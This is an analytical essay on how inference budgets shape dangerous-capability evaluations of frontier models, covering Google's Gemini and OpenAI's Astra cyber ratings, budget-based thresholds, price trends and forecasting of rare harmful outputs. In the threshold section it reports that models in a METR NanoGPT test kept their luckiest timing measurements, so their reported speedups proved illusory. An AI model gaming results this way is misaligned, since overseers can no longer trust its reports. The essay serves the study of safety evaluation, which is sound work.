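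Biology and chemistry tests involved a different kind of scarce resource, expert time. In August 2025 Google asked eight internal and seven external experts to try to get useful help from Deep Think with each stage of an attack. They estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model than with web searches alone. The card gives the number of experts but not the hours they spent. Google also ran multiple-choice tests 100 times, changing the order of the answers each time, and reported the average score. The repetitions made the score more precise, but they weren't designed to show what somebody could achieve by asking 100 times and keeping the best answer.

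Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and released it with extra protections, including limits on how much each user could ask. Later analysis convinced Google that the model had not reached the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below even the alert threshold, which Google attributed partly to an updated framework that it considered better calibrated to real-world harm. This change in how Google defined the danger apparently offset some or all of a generation's progress, so stating the testing budget would not have been enough to make the two results comparable.

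Another limitation of the August card is that Google's safety tests used a setup very close to the public version of Deep Think. The results are therefore better evidence of what ordinary subscribers could do with the model than of what it could do with hours to think. The Decoder reported that the public version, which reached bronze standard, was a faster variant of the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The gold-medal version took hours to solve its problems, and Google offered it only to selected mathematicians and researchers.

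Google did not adopt any of these practices in reply to Brown. It took the 32-hour budget from RE-Bench's designers and was using it six months before the Deep Think dispute. Its comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think is much closer to a reply, because it addresses the question Brown and Mowshowitz had argued about, but Google did not present it as one.

### What do 200 failures prove?

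Readers can use Google's attempt counts to check how much its negative results rule out. A model that fails ten independent attempts at a challenge could easily have a 10% or 20% chance of success per attempt. The upper limit on that chance, with 95% confidence, is about 26%. It falls to about 6% after 50 failures and about 1.5% after 200. An attacker with a 1.5% chance per attempt would need about 300 attempts to be 99% sure of succeeding at least once.

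Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard challenges, nearly double the number that Gemini 2.5 models had solved, which took it past the alert threshold. In preliminary results from 13 new challenges, each of which simulated a complete attack in several stages, it completed none. After these results, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

Google gives only a general range of 10 to 200 attempts for its cyber challenges. Ten attempts at each of the 13 challenges would have produced 130 failures, enough to show that the model's average chance of success was probably below about 2.5%. Individual challenges could still have been easier than that average, and the model might have solved one of them if someone had run it 20 or 30 times.

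Cybersecurity experts at Google also reviewed the results before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level. An expert who reads the attempts can often tell a model that nearly succeeded from one that never got past the first stage. If every attempt failed at the first stage for the same reason, 200 more would probably have made little difference. A company could make this evidence much more useful to outsiders by reporting how far the attempts got as well as how many succeeded.

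According to the Stanford lecture slides, safety evaluations typically use budgets of less than $100. Google's published figures don't include prices, so they neither confirm nor refute this. If 200 attempts at one challenge had cost under $100, each would have cost less than 50 cents on average, which is not much for an agent that can write scripts, run commands and search the web. At $5 an attempt, the same test would have cost $1,000 per challenge, the amount Brown suggested.

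Calvin's complaint about incentives applies here too. Readers can criticise Google's two 2025 reports in detail because they contain attempt counts, while the Gemini 3.1 Pro card has much less information to examine. A company that wanted to avoid awkward calculations would therefore have a reason to report as little as the card does.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI took 25 days to move from uncertainty about Astra to a firm conclusion. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a judgement it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations. It then expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company still described its evidence as preliminary. It classified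 Astra as Critical on September 1.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. Neither condition includes a price or a time limit.

OpenAI based its September decision on public and private benchmarks and on expert-led assessments. Its explanation also covered running costs. OpenAI described Astra as a significant advance on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra uses tokens much more efficiently.

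With better token efficiency, the same budget buys more capability. If Astra needs a fifth as many tokens as Sol to find a flaw, and the price per token is the same, an attacker can do with $10,000 on Astra what would have cost $50,000 on Sol. This matters for danger because more attackers have $10,000 than $50,000. But comparing the two models doesn't establish how much an attacker would need to spend to do what the Critical level describes.

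Some published scores show how results change with the budget. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

Even with four attempts, Sol did much worse than Astra did with one. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts, so its chances probably varied widely between tasks, as Gemma-2B's did. With three more attempts, Sol solved about 29% of the tasks it had failed at first, and Astra solved 93% of those it had failed. The number of tries therefore doesn't fully explain the newer model's advantage, at least on this benchmark and at this small scale.

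Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a larger budget can't improve that result. A larger budget could still raise its score on ExploitGym, where it reached 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for Sol. OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that it uses in the released product.

The missing budgets do little to weaken OpenAI's finding that Astra itself had the dangerous capability, because a larger budget could only have strengthened that finding.

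OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model, so it had not rated Sol Critical. But if Astra's advantage comes partly from needing fewer tokens, a state willing to spend far more on Sol might already have been able to do some of what made Astra Critical. The SRE-Bench results suggest that extra attempts would not have closed the whole gap. To find out, OpenAI would have to run Sol on the tasks that decided Astra's rating, with a budget large enough to offset Astra's efficiency, and see whether Sol still failed.

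OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement. *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model has its Critical abilities "with the right tools and access". This condition on the scaffold is useful because it tells readers that the finding doesn't apply to someone who only types questions into a chat window. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

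Later that month OpenAI faced a smaller version of Google's Deep Think problem. It had built "dots", continuously running agents based on Astra. Such an agent can use far more inference on a task than answering a single question would take, and users don't have to build the scaffold themselves. On September 29 OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about dots to Astra's system card, noting that they build on existing model and agent capabilities. Google had used similar reasoning in February when it argued that its framework did not require a new assessment. OpenAI at least documented dots in the same place as the model, so readers can consider whether the original tests ran long enough to cover them.

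## What would a threshold with a stated budget have to specify?

A company that wants to include a budget in a capability threshold has to state which tasks the model attempts, how often it must succeed, how much it may spend, and what that spending covers. The company also has to state which attacker the budget represents, what feedback the model gets, what date its prices come from, and when the company will test again. Changing any of these can change whether the same model meets the threshold.

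METR's note on measures of ability writes a model's score as *s*(*x*), where *x* is the amount spent, so *s* is the capability curve. A threshold with a budget applies to one point on that curve. It is met when the success rate *s*(*x*) at a stated budget *x* is at least a stated level *p*.

### An invented model

Suppose testers give a model 200 practice servers and measure the share it breaks into when it can spend a fixed amount on each. In this invented example, the model breaks into 5% of the servers at $10 per server, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 12 percentage points.

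| Budget per server | Share broken into |
|---|---|
| $10 | 5% |
| $100 | 17% |
| $1,000 | 29% |
| $10,000 | 41% |
| $100,000 | 53% |

If the company sets its threshold at half of the servers, the model has crossed it for an attacker who can spend $100,000 per server but not for one who can spend $10,000.

The company could also report what METR calls expenditure at a fixed score, which is the smallest budget at which the model reaches the required success rate, here about $56,000. The verdicts stay the same, but a reader can compare this figure with any attacker's budget, including that of an attacker the company didn't consider.

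METR points out that this figure is finite only if the model can reach the required score. It would be reassuring to know that a model could never break into half of the servers, but testers can't observe that. If they stop at $100,000 with the model at 45%, they know only that the figure is more than $100,000.

### What counts as success?

The 5% in the table is a share of servers, not the chance of breaking into any particular one, and Gemma-2B's results showed how much the two can differ. If a model had an independent 5% chance against every server on each $10 try, an attacker could spend $140 on 14 tries and have a better than even chance of breaking into any given server. The invented model needs $56,000 per server to break into half of them. Both models would score 5% at $10, so the company has to explain what the percentage measures.

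The threshold also has to specify how to treat statistical error. If the 200 servers are a sample of the servers an attacker might target, the 53% result has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A cautious company would treat the threshold as crossed if the top of that range reached half. A company that waited for the bottom to reach half would conclude that the model had not crossed it, even at $100,000.

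A 50% success rate is not the right level for every threat. METR notes that an improvement from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%. This is true for an attacker who gets only one chance before the defenders notice, but a ransomware gang that can move on to another victim may be satisfied with a 5% success rate.

The rules on feedback should match what the attacker would see. For a break-in, the model should get the server's responses but no hints from the testers. Someone also has to check that apparent successes are real. When METR (2026) had models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress. METR then re-ran the final versions of their training code and found no improvement over the starting point. Training times vary from run to run, and the models had kept their luckiest measurements.

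METR also recommends telling the model its budget and how the testers will score it, since someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day.

### What does the budget pay for?

METR argues that the amount spent should ideally include all costs, not just inference. In the NanoGPT tests, the models had continuous access to four powerful machines for experiments, and these machines accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Leaving them out would make a $10,000 run appear to cost between $1,000 and $3,000. METR thinks its setup was probably inefficient, so a careful user might spend less. An attacker would also have costs beyond inference, such as practice copies of the target's software or, for a biological weapon, laboratory work.

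Failed attempts belong in the budget because the attacker pays for them too. Scaffold work is harder to account for because it is a one-off cost. A $50,000 scaffold adds $50,000 to the cost of attacking one server, but only $50 per server to the cost of attacking 1,000.

Whether the budget includes the cost of the scaffold can determine whether the invented model crosses the threshold. An attacker with $100,000, a single target and a free public scaffold has a 53% success rate. If the same attacker must first spend $50,000 of that budget on a scaffold, the success rate is 49%, just short of the threshold.

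The company should also state whether the limit applies to each task or to the total. METR notes that a fixed budget for every task is not equivalent to the same average budget when the tester can shift it between tasks. Real attackers can spend a little on every server, give up on those that look hopeless and spend the rest of their budget on the others. A test with a rigid limit per server would underestimate what they can do.

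### Tokens, dollars or hours?

Tokens are the easiest unit to check because testing software counts them automatically. The count also stays the same when a company changes its prices. But a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, and some models need fewer tokens for the same job. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims that Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average. A fixed number of tokens would let each model do a different amount of work.

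A token limit is also a poor guide to cost. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost nearly $60. A token count leaves out experiments, laboratory work and engineers' time.

Dollars can cover all of these, and people usually describe an attacker's resources in dollars. But a dollar doesn't buy a fixed amount of inference. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model that had three different prices at its release, depending on whether the buyer used the developer's launch discount, its ordinary list price or a reseller. Large customers may also negotiate private discounts, and somebody who has stolen a model pays for computers instead of tokens.

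A budget in dollars needs a date and a price list, because token prices can also change suddenly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze theirs within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

Wall-clock time matters when defenders are racing to fix a flaw or an attacker needs results by a deadline. It measures spending poorly when work can run in parallel, as with Google's two-hour research attempts, and it varies with how fast the provider's computers are that day.

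METR prefers to state budgets in money when comparing models with human researchers, but suggests also reporting the equivalent in human time. At its assumed wage of $150 an hour, $2,400 is 16 hours of work. METR admits that this conversion is awkward when much of the money goes to experiments, because money spent on renting machines doesn't correspond to hours of human work.

The most practical solution is to state the budget in dollars and add a deadline if the threat has one. Each run's tokens and machine time should also be recorded so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. AISI similarly asks evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time.

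### How large should the budget be?

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi presented at ICML in 2026, proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose for one call to the model, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. Companies would also keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses, and auditors could request these records.

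This is attractive because the company knows the number and an auditor can verify it. Caparelli Piochi suggests signed technical specifications and logs as evidence, and thinks the EU could add all three proposals to its Code of Practice without waiting for new research. The reasoning records might help an auditor see why a model failed, but only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which the poster acknowledges is an open problem.

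However, a limit on each call doesn't cap the total for a task, because an agent can make hundreds of calls to complete one job, as the same poster notes. At $1 a call, a job that took 400 calls would cost $400. For models whose weights anyone can download, the developer can't enforce a maximum, and Caparelli Piochi would only require disclosure in the model's documentation. The product's maximum is best treated as the least a company should test, because any customer can easily reach it.

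Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting cost per success alongside the success rate, and this measure leads to a different answer. AISI suggests calculating it at several budgets and looking for the budget where it is lowest. Each success is expensive when the budget is very small, because there are hardly any successes. With a very large budget, much of the money goes to prolonging runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found in their own data on difficult tasks that cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows.

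The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place for an evaluator with limited money to stop, but it can be a bad choice for a threshold. If the invented model spends its full budget on every server, each success costs $200 at the $10 budget, about $590 at $100 and about $24,000 at $10,000. Stopping successful runs early would lower these figures but wouldn't change their order. A tester who minimized cost per success would therefore choose the $10 budget, at which the model breaks into only 5% of the servers.

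That result is very relevant to the criminals Irregular has in mind, who can target many systems, retry without consequences and need only occasional success. With $10,000, such an attacker could spend $10 on each of 1,000 similar servers and expect to break into about 50 of them. A company worried about this kind of crime should base its threshold on how the cost per success compares with what a break-in is worth to the attacker, instead of requiring success against half of all targets. An attacker who wants to get into one particular hospital can't choose easier victims, so a threshold for that attacker needs a success rate and a larger budget.

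### Comparing the model with hired humans

A company can also base the budget on what humans would charge for the same result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated "affordable" time horizons, the longest tasks that models have a better than even chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. It used fractions from a quarter down to a thirty-second. If a specialist would charge $20,000 to break into one of the invented servers, the model's success rate is 45% with a budget equal to that fee and 37% with a quarter of it.

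This approach suits thresholds for automated AI research, where the developer chooses between hiring people and running models. It is less suitable for thresholds concerning attackers who can't find anyone to hire.

One way to make the comparison is to use METR's expenditure horizon, the budget up to which a model matches a human. On NanoGPT, METR estimates that humans need about $2,500 of labour to speed up training by 1%. A model with a horizon of $3,000, the top of METR's range, can therefore match a human up to an improvement of about 1.2%. Running the model again for another $3,000 wouldn't necessarily double the gain, since it might find the same improvements.

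The $2,500 figure comes mainly from interviews with two contributors, with a language model's estimates as a rough check, and METR calls it highly uncertain. The horizon is also unstable if the human and model curves rise at similar rates, because a small error in either curve can greatly shift the point where they cross.

A more basic problem is that once a model beats humans at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon to report. METR observes that if this happened throughout AI research, many definitions of automated AI research would be met. So the measure stops giving a result at about the point where a company most needs a threshold.

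METR's ratio of human cost to model cost for the same result avoids this problem. If a human needs $10,000 to reach a given score and a model needs $2,000, the ratio is 5. The ratio remains meaningful however far ahead the model gets. Anthropic's research threshold, which allows a model to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces, amounts to a ratio of at least one-fifth. The ratio is undefined only when the model or the human can't reach the chosen score.

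### Choosing a plateau, or an attacker

Testing until the score plateaus would avoid the need to choose an attacker, but the invented model's score doesn't plateau in the range tested. METR says evaluators often stop when the curve's slope falls below some level. Each doubling of the invented model's budget adds 3.6 points, so a tester who stops when a doubling adds less than 4 points would stop at once, while one with a 3-point cutoff would still be spending at $100,000. The stopping rule therefore has to specify the slope, and that choice is as open to argument as the choice of a budget.

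The table shows the conclusion each method would lead to about the invented model if the product's highest setting costs $100 per server and a specialist charges $20,000.

| How the company chooses | Budget per server | Share broken into | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost per success | $10 | 5% | No |
| Product's highest setting | $100 | 17% | No |
| Resources of the poorer attacker | $10,000 | 41% | No |
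| Cost of a human specialist | $20,000 | 45% | No |
| Resources of the richer attacker | $100,000 | 53% | Yes |
| Plateau | None found | Unknown | No verdict |

For misuse, the attacker's resources are the best basis for the budget, but the company still has to say how much the attacker would spend on each target. A group with $1 million can spend $100,000 on each of ten targets, but only $10,000 on each of 100.

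### Would falling prices change the verdict?

If prices fell tenfold in a year, $10,000 would buy what $100,000 buys now. The attacker with $10,000 would then break into 53% of the servers using the same hypothetical model, so the model would have crossed the threshold unchanged. A 5.6-fold fall in prices would be enough to raise the success rate to 50%.

Prices for a given level of performance have fallen about that fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined old price lists with benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimated a factor of 13 a year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and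 games. The annual factor was about 75 when models had only just reached a given score, and 4.7 two years later.

But these studies compare the cheapest model available at each date, which is usually a new one. The price of an existing model hardly changes. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing a proprietary model's token price. Zhu tracked over 3,000 models and found that the price per token of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the poorer attacker would wait about 25 years for the invented model to become cheap enough.

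The step "with the same model" is therefore unrealistic if the attacker pays list prices, though a sudden price cut or a scaffold that wastes fewer tokens could change that. Someone with a copy of the weights benefits from cheaper hardware, but Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware costs for a given performance fall by only 30% a year. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would take about five years to bring the invented model within reach.

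A newer model is the more likely route. Zhu also calculated a capability-adjusted price index, which fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The whole decline came from more capable models entering the market at similar prices. The index fell in steps, and small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 nano accounted for much of two of the largest drops.

Zhu's index fell much more slowly than the other estimates partly because it covers models across the market, while Gundlach and colleagues concentrated on the best value, as an attacker would. Even so, Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026, so the earlier rate may not continue.

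The table shows how long it would take for $10,000 to buy what $56,000 buys now, if each rate held steady.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Time needed | What gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 75 times | 5 months | A given score, on any model |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 times | 8 months | A given score, on any model |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10 times | 9 months | A given score, on any model |
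| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5 times | 13 months | A given score, on any model |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 40% | 3.4 years | Tokens of a given quality |
| Zhu, existing models | 7% | 25 years | Tokens from the same model |

None of these estimates covers hacking. The closest is Gundlach and colleagues' result for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They estimated that the price fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the estimate relied on 13 data points, and its 90% interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise.

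An attacker cares about the cost of a finished job, which depends on both the number of tokens the model uses and their price. Zhu's data don't show whether this cost fell or rose. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. An earlier version of the paper reported a result on the price of completed tasks, which Zhu withdrew in November. Zhu's inconclusive result doesn't contradict Roodman and Bye, because Zhu's data on completed tasks included only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for a given score in Epoch AI's data.

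Meanwhile, the best available performance has been getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. So at first, only the richer attacker may be able to afford a dangerous ability, with the poorer one able to afford it several months later through a different model.

### When to test again

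A company should test every new model at the poorer attacker's budget, including small, cheap models that are less capable than its flagship. One of these may be the first model that can do a dangerous job for $10,000.

Existing models need less frequent testing. If the company has recorded tokens and machine time, it can recalculate the costs after a price cut without rerunning the model. For the invented model, halving the price would raise the poorer attacker's success rate from 41% to about 45%, a second halving would raise it to 48%, and a third would raise it above 50%. A company that updated the figures after each halving would get two warnings before the model crossed the threshold.

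New scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, by contrast, can change the curve itself, so the company has to rerun at least part of the test to find out by how much.

### A specimen threshold

A threshold for the richer attacker might read as follows. The figures are invented.

> The model crosses this threshold if a criminal group with one experienced security engineer could use it to break into at least half of our 200 private, well-defended test servers, spending no more than $100,000 and 30 days on each. The money covers inference, failed attempts, practice copies of the server and the engineer's time, at public prices on the first day of testing. The group can use any public scaffold. The model receives the server's responses but no hints from the testers. We test every new model, update the costs whenever prices change, and repeat part of the test every six months with the best new scaffolds.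 If we cannot show that the model would break into fewer than half of the servers, we treat the threshold as crossed.

An outsider could check much of this from the company's records, but some of it requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether the test servers resemble those of the hospitals and power companies that the threshold is meant to protect. If the test servers are much easier to break into, the company will apply strong safeguards too early, and if they are harder to break into, it will apply them too late. Somebody also has to decide what makes an engineer "experienced", since a very good one could rescue runs that others would abandon.

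The company also needs a rule for what it may infer from smaller tests. Testing all 200 servers at the full $100,000 each would cost $20 million, so the company would probably spend less on most of them and extrapolate. Two teams could fit different curves to the same results, one reaching 48% at $100,000 and the other 52%.

The choice of attacker is the biggest judgement call. A model that could break into 49% of the servers at $100,000 per server would fall just below this threshold. If its success rate kept rising by 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, a state that spent $10 million per server would break into 73% of them. The company would need a separate threshold for states, or a good reason for leaving them out.

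## Can a model be tested at the budget an attacker could spend?

A company can usually afford to match a poor attacker's budget, but not a state's. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average at 50 million tokens, so a test with 100 tasks and five runs per task costs about $5,000. Noam Brown thinks a state could spend $10 million on one task. If each run had that budget, the same test would cost $5 billion.

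Some tasks cost more than AISI's average. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. But even at $100 a run, the whole test would cost only $50,000.

Whatever its budget, an attacker also has the advantage of needing only one success, while an evaluator has to estimate how likely success is. Suppose a company pays for a single $10 million run against one server, and the model fails. The company has learned very little, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time would still fail one run in ten. If the model's success rate were one half, it would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. The company would need about five failed runs, costing $50 million, to be fairly confident that the model's success rate against that server was below half.

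Falling prices won't close the gap between evaluation budgets and what an attacker could spend. MIRI reports that the cost of running evaluations on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, has fallen about 73-fold a year. But lower prices also let the attacker buy more with $10 million, and MIRI finds that the largest token budget a model can use productively has been growing.

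### Projecting from cheaper runs

AISI suggests that evaluators may have to estimate the results of long runs from shorter, cheaper ones. This takes four steps:

1. Record how much each run had spent when it first succeeded.
2. Treat runs that hit the spending limit as incomplete, not as failures.
3. Fit a curve to the results.
4. Extend the curve to the attacker's budget, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.

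Because runs are expensive, the first step is to measure success at every budget from a single set of runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* scores each run as 0 until the token count at which it first succeeds and as 1 from then on. The average over all runs gives the success rate at every budget up to the token limit.

When a run hits the limit without succeeding, the tester knows only that any success would have come later. Statisticians call such data right-censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year medical trial. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Its method assumes that the stopping point doesn't depend on when the run would have succeeded, after accounting for what was known at the start. A fixed token limit satisfies this condition. Abandoning runs that look hopeless violates it, because the stopped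 runs are then worse than the ones that continue.

A run that fails within its budget might also have failed with a larger one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because its budget ran out. A tester who assumed that all of these runs were cut short would greatly overestimate how many would succeed with a larger budget.

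Even a model that runs out of tokens may not benefit from more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed model that often used up its token budget on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges. Simulated increases in that budget barely improved its success rate. The fitted curve therefore has to allow for some runs that would not succeed at any budget.

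The right shape for the curve depends on whether it describes one task or many. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* proposes an S-shaped curve for each task, where success is unlikely below a certain number of tokens and becomes likely over a fairly narrow range above it. A benchmark's average can rise smoothly, by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, because the curves for its tasks rise at different budgets.

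That steady rise can continue only while the benchmark still has unsolved tasks that the model could solve with a larger budget. It is also a poor guide to any particular target. A test with a $100 budget may not distinguish a hospital network that the model could break into for $50,000 from one it could never break into.

The last step is the hardest, because small errors grow as the prediction moves further from the tested budgets. The invented model from the previous section breaks into 5% of servers at $10 each and gains 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending. If testers had only cheap runs and could only narrow the gain to between 8 and 16 points, they would predict a success rate between 21% and 37% at $1,000, and between 53% and 101% at $10 million, which is six tenfold increases above $10.

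At the steeper slope, the line would have to bend before $10 million, because a success rate of 101% is impossible. Cheap runs can't show where it would bend. The interval also accounts only for uncertainty about the slope, so the true answer may lie outside the interval if the line is the wrong shape.

### How accurate have such forecasts been?

Most published tests cover two or three orders of magnitude, and the best-documented ones increase the number of attempts rather than the length of each run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) examines whether a small test can predict the most dangerous response a model would give to a much larger set of requests.

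They used a language model to write up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request they calculated *p*, the probability that a Claude model would give a particular harmful answer. They converted *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assumed that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψₙ + *b*

Here ψₙ is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the small test, then extended the line to larger values of *n*.

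Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the most successful of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. These last two figures imply that the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average error was less than 2 percentage points. An average error that small is reassuring if a user asks once, but less so if an attacker can ask a million times. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

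Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote complete answers. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective request would work more than half the time.

These results are encouraging, but they concern whether a model will reveal information it normally refuses to give, not whether it can carry out a long attack. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones. The requests in both came from the same source, and the simulated adversaries didn't adapt to the model's responses. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, think the method could extend to billions of requests, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

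Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used a small part of a dataset to forecast success over as many as 1,000 attempts at a problem, then checked the forecasts against the full dataset. It contained 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and bypassing safety training.

A common method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts, performed particularly badly. It often predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems. Another existing method consistently underestimated the success rate over many attempts.

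Their own method, the most accurate of those tested, estimates how widely the problems vary in difficulty. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt, *p*, varies across problems according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The predicted share of problems solved in *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over that distribution.

As with Gemma-2B, the result depends heavily on how much difficulty varies between problems. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts on average. If all the problems are equally hard, 1,000 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. If success rates instead follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 1%, but 1,000 attempts at each will solve only about 37%. Kazdan and colleagues therefore recommend using most of the test attempts on the hardest problems, since results on easy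 ones do little to help predict the success rate after hundreds of attempts.

They acknowledge that they could only check forecasts several orders of magnitude shorter than those AI companies need. With 10,000 attempts per problem, they couldn't measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000. Their method assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures.

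Researchers have since found more efficient ways to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers so that they appear often enough to count, then corrects the estimate for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another method, which could supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues' forecasts need. Either method could help an evaluator estimate a one-in-a-million probability without a million attempts, but they don't predict what a model would do in a much longer run.

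There is less evidence for long runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* finds that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens are enough to tell successive models apart. Predicting either model's success rate at 1 billion tokens is harder, and the paper also finds it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the performance of four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, but each one's gains shrank after a certain point. Extrapolating in a straight line from the steepest part of a system's curve would have overestimated its performance at 100 million tokens.

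The slowdown can also lead to the opposite mistake of underestimating an attacker, who could switch to several independent runs at that point and may do better than a projection from one long run suggests.

### What can break a projection

A model's performance can plateau just beyond the budgets tested. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were asked to improve another model with further training. Extra tokens helped on easier benchmarks, but on harder ones the gains soon leveled off. When a task needed a different strategy from the one an agent started with, the agent mostly used the extra tokens to refine its original strategy.

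Evaluators can't safely assume that success will rise with budget at the rate seen on another test either. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. The unnamed model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* barely improved on Cybench, so the rate depends on the model and the test setup as well as the tasks.

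A projection can also be too low, because models can complete some tasks only with large budgets. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, a tester limited to 10 million tokens would have had no completed attacks to fit a curve to.

A tester can use a model's success rate at each stage of an attack to estimate its chance of completing the whole attack, without seeing it do so. If the model gets through each of three stages one time in ten, the estimate is 1 in 1,000. But this will be wrong if success at one stage makes the next one easier, or if the model would have found a route that skips a stage.

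A new scaffold can improve a model's results more than extending an old curve would predict. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on tests involving buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The model initially exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

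Telling a model its budget may change the curve too. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents could check at any time how much of their 10 hours and 5 million tokens remained. An agent that paces itself will behave differently with 500 million tokens, so a short run may not resemble the start of a long one.

Finally, a few runs can miss a rare success. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each run has a 59% chance of failing five runs in a row.

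Small numbers of tasks and runs also make it hard to identify a plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a curve as nearly flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs each, every success adds 0.2 points, so two additional successes in that last doubling would be enough for the curve to count as rising.

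### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to work out the "minimum informative budget", the smallest budget at which a failure reflects the model's limits more than the budget's. To find it, AISI checks whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it solves in at least two separate runs) has stopped rising as the budget grows.

This would give evaluators a reason to choose 50 million tokens over 5 million, or to stop at 5 million if a larger budget adds nothing. It could also save money, since testers might need very large budgets only for the hardest tasks. AISI already tests frontier models at several budgets and uses very large ones for the hardest tasks.

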